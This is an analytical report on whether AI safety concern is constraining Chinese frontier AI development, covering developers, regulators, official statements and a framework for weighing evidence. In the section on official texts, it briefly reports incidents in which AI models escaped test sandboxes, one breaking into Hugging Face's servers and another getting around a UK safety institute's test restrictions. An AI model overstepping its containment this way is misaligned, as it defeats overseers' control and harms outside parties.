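# Signs that AI safety concern is constraining frontier development in China

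## Who builds and who governs frontier AI in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. China's leading developers of such models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Tencent. Several ministries and agencies regulate them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Around 2020, some of the country's most prominent computer scientists began to warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophes or escape human control, and China's leaders have since adopted some of the same language. Official texts alone can't show whether this concern changes what the companies build and release, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

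### Safety, security and control

The word *anquan* covers both safety and security. An official text that calls for AI *anquan* may be about accidents, cyberattacks, political content or national security, and often readers can tell which only from the context.

In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Chinese Communist Party's top leaders set economic and social policy for about five years, issued a decision that briefly mentioned AI. The party's English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both translations use "safety", but the Chinese word can also mean "security". With that meaning, the clause describes a plan to protect AI systems from hackers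 and foreign powers, or to police their output, rather than a plan to check whether they are dangerous.

Sheehan argues for the safety reading based on where the clause appears. It is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biological hazard monitoring, while AI-generated content comes up elsewhere in the document. So the drafters probably had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But the clause also directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity, and the party's follow-up texts differed in focus. An official explainer listed employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the party newspaper called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

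The CAC's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that their purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. A reader who misunderstood *anquan* could mistake them for tests of catastrophic risk.

The word "control" is also ambiguous. For years senior officials called for "controllable" AI, and they seem to have meant national control over the technology. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping ended a speech with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) accepts that the phrase covers more than an AI system going rogue, but thinks it would certainly include that.

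AI safety researchers use "loss of control" in a narrower sense, to mean that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. "Frontier risks" are loss of control and large-scale help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The term does not cover censorship, privacy or the labelling of synthetic media, however strict the rules on them are.

### The developers and their flagships

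A model's weights are the numerical values it acquires in training. Some developers publish them ("open weights"), which lets anyone with enough hardware run and modify the model. Others keep them closed and sell access through their own apps or through an API, which other companies' software can connect to. In early December 2026, the six developers stood as follows.

- DeepSeek, a company with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, has open weights. Franzen (2026), reporting for VentureBeat on the September launch of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, described a model of 552 billion parameters under a licence that permits commercial use. An October upgrade of this relatively small model brought it closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.
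- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November with 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and has since published the full weights. It is the largest open model in the world by parameter count, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).
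- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. The status of its weights is uncertain (more below).
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had Seed 2.1 as its flagship as of early October. The company offers it through its Doubao app and its cloud, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported in June, and keeps to proprietary models.
- Tencent, the games and messaging group, builds the Hunyuan family, which has industrial uses in games and 3D work. Whether its current top model has open weights is unconfirmed.

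On the day GLM-5.4 appeared, Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) quoted Z.ai's plan to release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). That same day, the French developer Mistral began hosting the model on its own servers, in a catalogue that it says consists of its own models and outside open-weight ones. Mistral must therefore have some access to the weights. Z.ai could have granted that access privately, so the listing is good but not conclusive evidence of a public release.

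Chinese companies have business reasons to keep model weights closed, so closed weights are not a reliable sign of caution. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, opened the top Qwen 3.8 model, then kept Qwen4-Max closed. Webster thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was most likely commercial, because Alibaba owns a huge cloud, can serve customers itself and wants them to buy its other services. Startups with few chips gain more from giving a model away, because the attention helps them raise money and hire. According to the headlines in DoNews' *字节Seed*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, insists on models that are proprietary and developed wholly in-house.

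### How far behind the American models

A fair estimate is that released Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year. In August 2026 Webster described the Silicon Valley consensus as a gap of roughly six months between the leading open Chinese models and the leading American ones. On 1 December Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Most of the site's most popular open models are Chinese, so this figure can serve as a rough proxy, but only that, for the gap between China and the United States.

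Single rankings make the gap look even smaller. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Results also vary between tests. Alibaba reported that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding benchmark, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 59.6.

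All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post from August, says that Z.ai probably ships a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have much better models internally. If so, the time American companies spend on testing makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the best Chinese models, released or not, are more than six months behind the best American ones. The gap also varies by skill. American and British government testers rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber abilities.

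Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems prove unexpectedly dangerous, the Americans will probably run into the trouble first. Officials who believe this can care about the risk and still postpone limits.

### Which body can do what

The CAC has the most direct power over companies. It built a compulsory registration system for algorithms and later adapted it to generative AI. It was also the lead signatory of the main generative AI regulation, the Interim Measures of July 2023. Its specialised teams audit models, mainly for their answers on politically sensitive subjects. Filings of generative AI services with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

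The CAC does not get everything it wants. Its first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, and the final text was softer. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, signed it second, ahead of five other ministries and agencies. Signature order roughly reflects rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. The commission has also promoted reviews of how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence, which gives it a way to slow a regulator.

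The Interim Measures are broad, and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the technical documents on how developers can comply. If tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, ever become routine in China, a TC260 standard is a likely place for the instructions.

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 until the CAC overtook it around 2020. In 2021 the ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control, but the norms were non-binding and carried no penalties. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry. Its research academy, CAICT, tests models and brings companies together to make voluntary commitments. The Ministry of Commerce handles exports.

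Shanghai AI Lab, a state-affiliated research institute, is one of China's most productive sources of technical safety research. Both the lab and CnAISDA, the network China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, can supply regulators with expertise, but blocking a model is up to the ministries.

Chinese officials also have informal influence over AI companies. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet its leadership and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The apparent motive was to protect secrets and talent, but the episode suggests that officials would not need a new law to stop a release that frightened them.

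### Five points at which a model can meet a limit

Safety concern could first constrain a model at the training stage, when a developer decides how much computing power to spend and which data to use, and when a government could require a licence for the largest runs. Current plans are for larger models. Z.ai's management expects to launch a flagship of about 3 trillion parameters in December, four times the size of its present base model, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026), and in August ByteDance was reportedly discussing one of more than 5 trillion. Safety concern could lead a developer to shrink or cancel such a plan, or to take the milder step of filtering the training data. Alibaba said that it removed data aimed at improving attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training set. American export controls also limit the supply of chips, and from outside, a delay caused by a chip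 shortage can look much like caution. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that a shortage of high-end chips might be holding up DeepSeek's R2 model.

Next, a company can use a finished model for its own coding and research before releasing it. Loss of control could begin during this internal use, even if the model is never released. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they largely don't cover models used only in-house. Outsiders would rarely learn of a limit on internal use unless the company announced it. If Interconnects is right that Z.ai releases its models within days, though, its period of purely internal use is short.

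Chinese regulation is strongest when a model is offered to the public, because providers must register before they launch. This is also the stage at which a developer can most easily correct problems, since a company that runs the model on its own servers can filter requests, suspend users, repair a fault or withdraw the model.

A developer that releases the weights gives up those options. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. A developer worried about misuse therefore has good reason to offer the service first and the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Webster argues that Beijing could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it cannot have seen an unacceptable risk in them. That follows only if officials considered the risk before each release.

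Exports are the newest area of regulation. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and certain other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought that many observers had overreacted, since the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. They also reported that people they trust think the real target may be deals like the sale of the Chinese startup Manus to a Western buyer. As drafted, the rule would restrict a private transfer to one foreign company more than the release of weights that anyone can download, whereas a measure against frontier risks should do the opposite.

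## Choosing the signs and deciding what each would prove

Concern about frontier risks constrains a developer when it makes the developer do something later, differently or not at all, to its own disadvantage. Establishing this means comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the concern, which nobody can observe. Suppose a developer holds back a model's weights for a month to strengthen its safeguards. If it would otherwise have published them on launch day, the concern delayed the release by a month. If its engineers needed the month anyway to finish the software for running the model, the concern caused no delay, whatever reason the company gave.

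The concern can belong to anyone with power over the decision, including a regulator, and the motive can be self-interested. Webster suggests that a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those China faced over Covid. If an official stopped a release to avoid that, the decision would count as a sign because the official would be acting on a frontier risk.

A minor constraint means weeks of delay or a restricted feature. A major one means months of delay, a cancelled release, or a training run that the developer shrinks or stops. Minor constraints show that somebody takes the risks seriously enough to accept a delay or restriction, but only major ones would noticeably slow the Chinese frontier. Estimates of the gap between the Chinese and American frontiers are too rough to show a three-week delay to one model.

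### Signs that analysts have proposed

A sign is an observable fact that is more likely if safety concern constrains developers than if it does not. Few analysts have written down in advance which facts they would accept as signs, and without such a list it is easy to pick a sign afterwards that fits whatever happened.

In August 2024, Sheehan proposed watching whether China created or strengthened institutions focused on frontier safety. He noted that regulators could write those institutions' evaluations into rules requiring developers to test for certain risks. He thought a body with a role similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, would be an even stronger signal. Its mission, leadership and powers would show what the government cared about.

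An institute's powers turned out to matter most. China launched CnAISDA, its counterpart to those institutes, six months later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that CnAISDA was a coalition that mainly represented China abroad and did not seem set up to test models. A test that developers must pass is therefore a better sign than a new institute, which they may be free to ignore.

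That October, the same three authors named two more signs in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary for AI Frontiers. The first is whether Chinese developers comply with the safety commitments they have signed. The second is whether CnAISDA takes on a domestic role, which they would count as stronger evidence that China's leaders are focused on frontier risks. Outsiders can check at least part of the first, because some commitments require a company to produce a document that sets risk thresholds and the response to crossing them.

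Webster looks at the state instead of the companies. He expects officials to curb open releases if, and only if, risks that they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts that a more capable hacking model would be enough by itself, because China is already very vulnerable to states such as the US, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help to create a new pathogen might be enough, as might a major incident in America. Even then, officials could decide that filtered training data or better-trained refusals were sufficient and allow the weights to be released. Any state intervention that follows a new danger would support his view, even if it stops short of a ban on open weights.

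Webster also objects that asking why Beijing hasn't barred open releases assumes there was a reason to expect it to. He compares this to American scholars repeatedly asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer. His objection has some force against most of the signs here, because they largely follow what safety advocates in Britain and America have asked of their own governments. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official with that view could worry a great deal about frontier risks and respond with tests, monitoring and emergency plans, without considering a halt to training.

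The closest thing to a regular record is *State of AI Safety in China*, a report series from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the 2026 edition and an interactive companion website on 14 July. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on an earlier edition, Ng listed its topics as government policy, technical research, China's positions abroad, expert and public opinion, and industry practice. Ng also arranged the policies in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards.

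The reports' most precise counts are of research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. The growth is good evidence that Chinese researchers care about the subject, but companies can ignore the research when they decide what to release.

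Concordia AI has also named a sign closer to regulation. In issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*, it describes a key near-term indicator as whether and when a new AI safety group within the standards committee TC260 issues an updated system of standards.

### Signs that are only implied

Compute licences, withheld releases and safety staffing are reasonable signs that safety concern is constraining Chinese developers, but nobody seems to have proposed them as such in advance. Choosing them relies on inference from things people wrote for other purposes.

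Withheld releases have the best support as a sign. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) includes a Concordia AI researcher's comment on the delay. The researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, and took the delay to show that Chinese labs were getting more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. An expert has therefore treated a delayed release as evidence, but only after the delay had happened.

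There is even less on staffing. Concordia AI listed ByteDance's new safety department among the developments worth reporting in October. A 2023 paper by Chinese and Western scientists, which Sheehan describes, urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. That provides a benchmark for safety spending, if companies ever publish the figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies on risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and several other areas. Any of these could supply a sign, but a good grade doesn't show that a company gave anything up.

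Two more signs come from data that others collect. The first is whether developers publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Publication is easy to check, but a company that publishes nothing may still test in private. The second sign is the level of risk that Concordia AI's platform measures in released models. Those risks should fall if concern is changing how developers train and protect their models.

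Almost nothing that analysts of China have written suggests compute licences as a sign. CnAISDA's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks and for the ability to curb dangerous models, but it mentions neither licences nor computing power. This report includes compute licences because a licence could stop a dangerous model before it existed, and a developer could not satisfy it by filing paperwork on launch day.

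### Four questions for grading a sign

One test of a safety measure is whether it addresses frontier risks. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began to build a safety benchmark for large models, and Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gave data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as the concerns behind it. A company could spend heavily on both without checking whether its model can help make a pathogen. Sometimes a test is designed to cover frontier risks but is then used for other ones. The benchmark from CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, included items on whether models seek power, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An institution can also acknowledge a frontier risk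 without meaning to do much about it. Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon.

Whether a measure binds developers depends on what would happen to one that refused to comply. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but issue 23 of *AI Safety in China* found no new legal requirements in it. CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. A measure can still bind developers without being a legal requirement, since Chinese officials can reportedly get a company's employees to hand in their passports.

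What a developer gives up should be assessed separately from whether a measure is binding, because a voluntary step can demand more than a binding rule. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but Sheehan points out that it placed no new requirements on its signatories. Relevant losses include lost sales, chips used for testing, and weaker performance after a developer filters its training data. These losses are evidence of safety concern because a company without that concern has no reason to accept them.

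The last and most important of the four questions is whether the same thing would have happened without any safety concern. Closed weights are a weak sign by this test, since Alibaba and ByteDance have commercial reasons to keep weights closed. A likelihood ratio quantifies the answer. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In an invented example, developers constrained by safety concern publish their weights at least a month after launch in 60 of every 100 releases. Other developers do the same in 20 of every 100, for technical or commercial reasons. The likelihood ratio of such a delay is 60/20, or 3. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a developer was constrained, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 3 after seeing the delay. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, which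 is more than double the original but still below half.

An observation that is equally likely whether or not safety concern is constraining development has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however much coverage it gets. The other three questions help to estimate the ratio. Governments and companies that don't worry about frontier risks will seldom produce a measure that addresses those risks, binds developers and costs them money, so the ratio for such a measure has a small denominator.

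### Rival causes and the traces they leave

A chip shortage can delay a model or limit who may use it. In July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that it still planned to release the full weights within days. That combination points to a shortage, because publishing the weights lets others run the model when the company lacks the chips to do so itself. A company worried about misuse would withhold the weights and keep its own service running.

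At the training stage, the effects of safety concern are much harder to separate from those of a chip shortage. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry building around its compute constraints, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to industry constraints and partly to government policy. An outsider might have to wait until a company gets more chips. If the larger model then appears promptly, the shortage was probably the cause of the delay.

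Companies also close their weights for commercial reasons, but they then give any paying customer access to the full model. A company that feared misuse would restrict its paying customers too, by checking who they were or blocking some requests. Commercial decisions about weights also tend to change with the market. Webster notes that when Alibaba went back to open weights for its top model with Qwen 3.8, it sought a share of revenue from outside companies that run the model, as Moonshot had done.

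A show of caution can be marketing, because saying that a model needs extra protection implies that it is powerful. News of the delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights came with Z.ai's claim that the model rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. The length of the delay and what the company did during it are better evidence of safety concern than the announcement.

Fear of technology leaking abroad produces restrictions that depend on nationality. Foreign buyers need approval and engineers can't travel, while Chinese customers keep the same model and features. The same fear could also lead officials to keep model weights closed, since anyone can download open ones, and from outside that would look just like a safety measure. An observer could tell the two apart by checking whether domestic users are restricted too, because a Chinese criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one.

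Political content control shows up in what models refuse to discuss. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* collects tests in which Chinese models decline to answer, evade the question or repeat official positions when asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. A model could therefore pass a compulsory "safety" test and still write working code for a cyberattack.

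Political control would be a less convincing explanation for a ban on open weights. Webster thinks officials are confident that they control the domestic internet. Identity checks and surveillance would make an AI-assisted protest campaign traceable, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware.

Diplomacy explains many of the statements and some of the institutions. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making, and Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. When they wrote, CnAISDA's website was only in English. The organisation's English name puts "safety" before "development",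 the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

Measures with a diplomatic cause tend to appear around summits and impose no requirements on companies at home. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. A rule would be harder to explain as diplomacy if it were published in Chinese, addressed to Chinese developers and still in force after the summit.

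The table grades how strongly each sign would count as evidence if someone found it. The grades are rough judgements, where "weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2, "moderate" means 2 to 5, and "strong" means more than 5.

| Sign | Who proposed it | Point of constraint | Strength if found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence tied to training compute | Nobody in advance | Training | Strong if officials can refuse it because of frontier risks |
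| Compulsory dangerous-capability tests | Sheehan | Public launch, release of weights | Strong if failing blocks the release |
| State intervention after a new danger | Webster | Release of weights | Strong if domestic users face limits too |
| Model withheld, delayed or limited by its developer | Implied by a Concordia AI researcher | Public launch, release of weights | Moderate for weeks, strong for months |
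| Compliance with company commitments | AI Frontiers | Any, depending on the pledge | Moderate; weak if it only produces a document |
| Domestic role for CnAISDA | AI Frontiers | Public launch, if it tests models | Moderate; strong if it can block a release |
| New safety institution or standards | Sheehan, AI Safety in China | None until a regulator enforces them | Weak |
| Safety staff and spending | Implied by Concordia AI's reporting | Training, internal use | Weak; moderate if the staff can delay a launch |
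| Published safety results | Implied by SemiAnalysis's count | Public launch | Weak |
| Better measured safety | Implied by Concordia AI's monitoring | Training, public launch | Moderate if it covers frontier risks |
| More safety research papers | Tracked by Concordia AI | None | Weak |

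## Official statements and new safety bodies

Between July 2024 and November 2026, the party's public language about AI risk went from one ambiguous clause on oversight to a warning about human survival. The change makes it politically safer for regulators to act, but none of the four main texts of the period places binding requirements on developers.

### Four texts, from the Third Plenum to *Qiushi*

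The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight has more formal weight than the three later texts because it is part of a decision by the party's Central Committee. It tasked the state with building an oversight system and placed no requirements on developers. Singer and colleagues call it the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point. In the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's official AI safety institute. CnAISDA launched in February 2025. The plenum probably helped a campaign for such an institute that was already under way, since Chinese experts had advocated one at a Beijing conference in June 2024.

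The second text comes from Xi Jinping. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to the official readout, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These systems would also be the state's responsibility, but Singer and colleagues thought the language was concrete enough to suggest that regulation might follow.

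In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That requirement sets no level that a company must reach. The Politburo session may not have prompted the guidelines, since a safety framework written under the CAC's guidance had already described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, seven months before Xi spoke.

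Officials also cite the Politburo sessions to support faster development. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) recalled that Xi had chaired both sessions and had stressed that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for China. Yu is president of CAICT, which tests models for safety.

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, when he called for better measures against loss of control in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, also quotes him as saying that AI must be "always under human control". He listed the same three systems as in 2025 (monitoring, warning and emergency response), along with laws and regulations. His audience was international,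 so repeating the list does not prove that China had failed to build these systems.

Safety was the second of Xi's four points, after openness and innovation. The summary in 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) lists encouragement for open source under the first point. Xi compared AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily, according to 央视网's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026). His concrete promises were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and new centres for international cooperation on AI applications. None of this gave Chinese companies a reason to hold back a model.

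A week later, 钟 (2026) appealed to developers more directly in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website and a much less authoritative source. 钟 described an accident at OpenAI that month. The company was testing the hacking ability of two models in an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers. 钟 asked the world's leading AI companies to proceed cautiously, fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely.

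Zhong blamed the OpenAI accident on America's market-led approach to AI, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation. The first criticism looked weaker after August, when The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Chinese official who took the OpenAI accident seriously would have had the same reason to worry about Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public.

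On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) summarises the article's warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". Even so, Sheehan says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

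The party sets out its theory in *Qiushi*, but the journal publishes articles with quite different emphases, as Yu's shows. Some readers may take the November article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for a slowdown, and Chinese developers talk openly about the process it warns of. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Three weeks is too short to judge whether the article will lead to any rules.

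### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay setting out a plan to slow the development of new models. He argued that America could safely slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian states allowed, and named the Chinese Communist Party as the main one. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

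Within days, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Editorials there and in *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, accused Amodei of planning to hold back Chinese companies and then use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime without China. They also argued that American companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulation that shuts out their competitors.

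In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that these attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China and barely mentioned slowing down. They compared the attacks with the reaction in June and July, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave those statements some coverage, but the government did not respond. This supports the view that the export controls and the criticism of the party provoked the response to Amodei's essay, although the essay may simply have been harder to ignore.

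The foreign ministry's response to President Trump two weeks later also suggests that its statements about AI mostly reflect China's relations with whoever has just spoken. Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", a term that might have prompted a remark about hype or danger. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that the ministry politely said it "attaches importance" to the change.

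State media can also publish the case for caution when a Chinese scientist makes it. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that safety should be the top priority. The headline included the words "Better slow than sorry". China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own, so the interview shows that the argument is allowed in China, but not that the government accepts it.

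Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than outright rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In conversations, some influential members of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in a slowdown as one possible response. People who talk to American researchers are probably more open to such ideas than their colleagues, and Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is in no way embracing a slowdown.

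Beijing's rejection of the essay provides very little evidence about whether safety concern constrains Chinese developers, because the government would have refused a plan to cut off its chips whether or not it was frightened of AI. Acceptance would have been strong evidence of concern, but Amodei's terms made it almost impossible.

### The talks with the United States

The AI dialogue that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 was due to hold its next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders also wanted people to keep a role in military decision-making. jacquesthibs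 points out that the Chinese government's published account is brief and adds little.

Bessent's point resembles Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. Both concern how armed forces use AI, and neither affects what DeepSeek or Alibaba may train or publish. "Joint guardrails" could cover commercial models, but the phrase is Trump's and could equally mean a hotline. Until Chinese officials describe the guardrails in their own words, the phrase is almost no evidence of constraint in China.

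Talks could still lead to limits on development later. A government that fears falling behind has more reason to restrict its own companies if it expects its rival to accept similar limits. The talks could therefore matter a good deal if the two sides ever discuss testing or release rules for their most capable models.

### CnAISDA and Sheehan's test

Sheehan suggested judging a Chinese safety institute by its leadership, mission and powers. CnAISDA does well on leadership. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* about extreme AI risks. Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. CnAISDA's main public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister,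 although its website does not list her.

CnAISDA's mission is also closer to frontier risks than those of some foreign counterparts. France and India announced their institutes a month earlier, in January 2025, without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas CnAISDA's founding document addresses catastrophic risks. But in the article that announced CnAISDA's launch, Fu defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. CnAISDA's best-known advocate was therefore not pressing developers to stop releasing open models, the practice that most worries many safety researchers.

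CnAISDA had little power. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua University. Britain's institute tests models, which CnAISDA does not, and started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry, if any, backed it.

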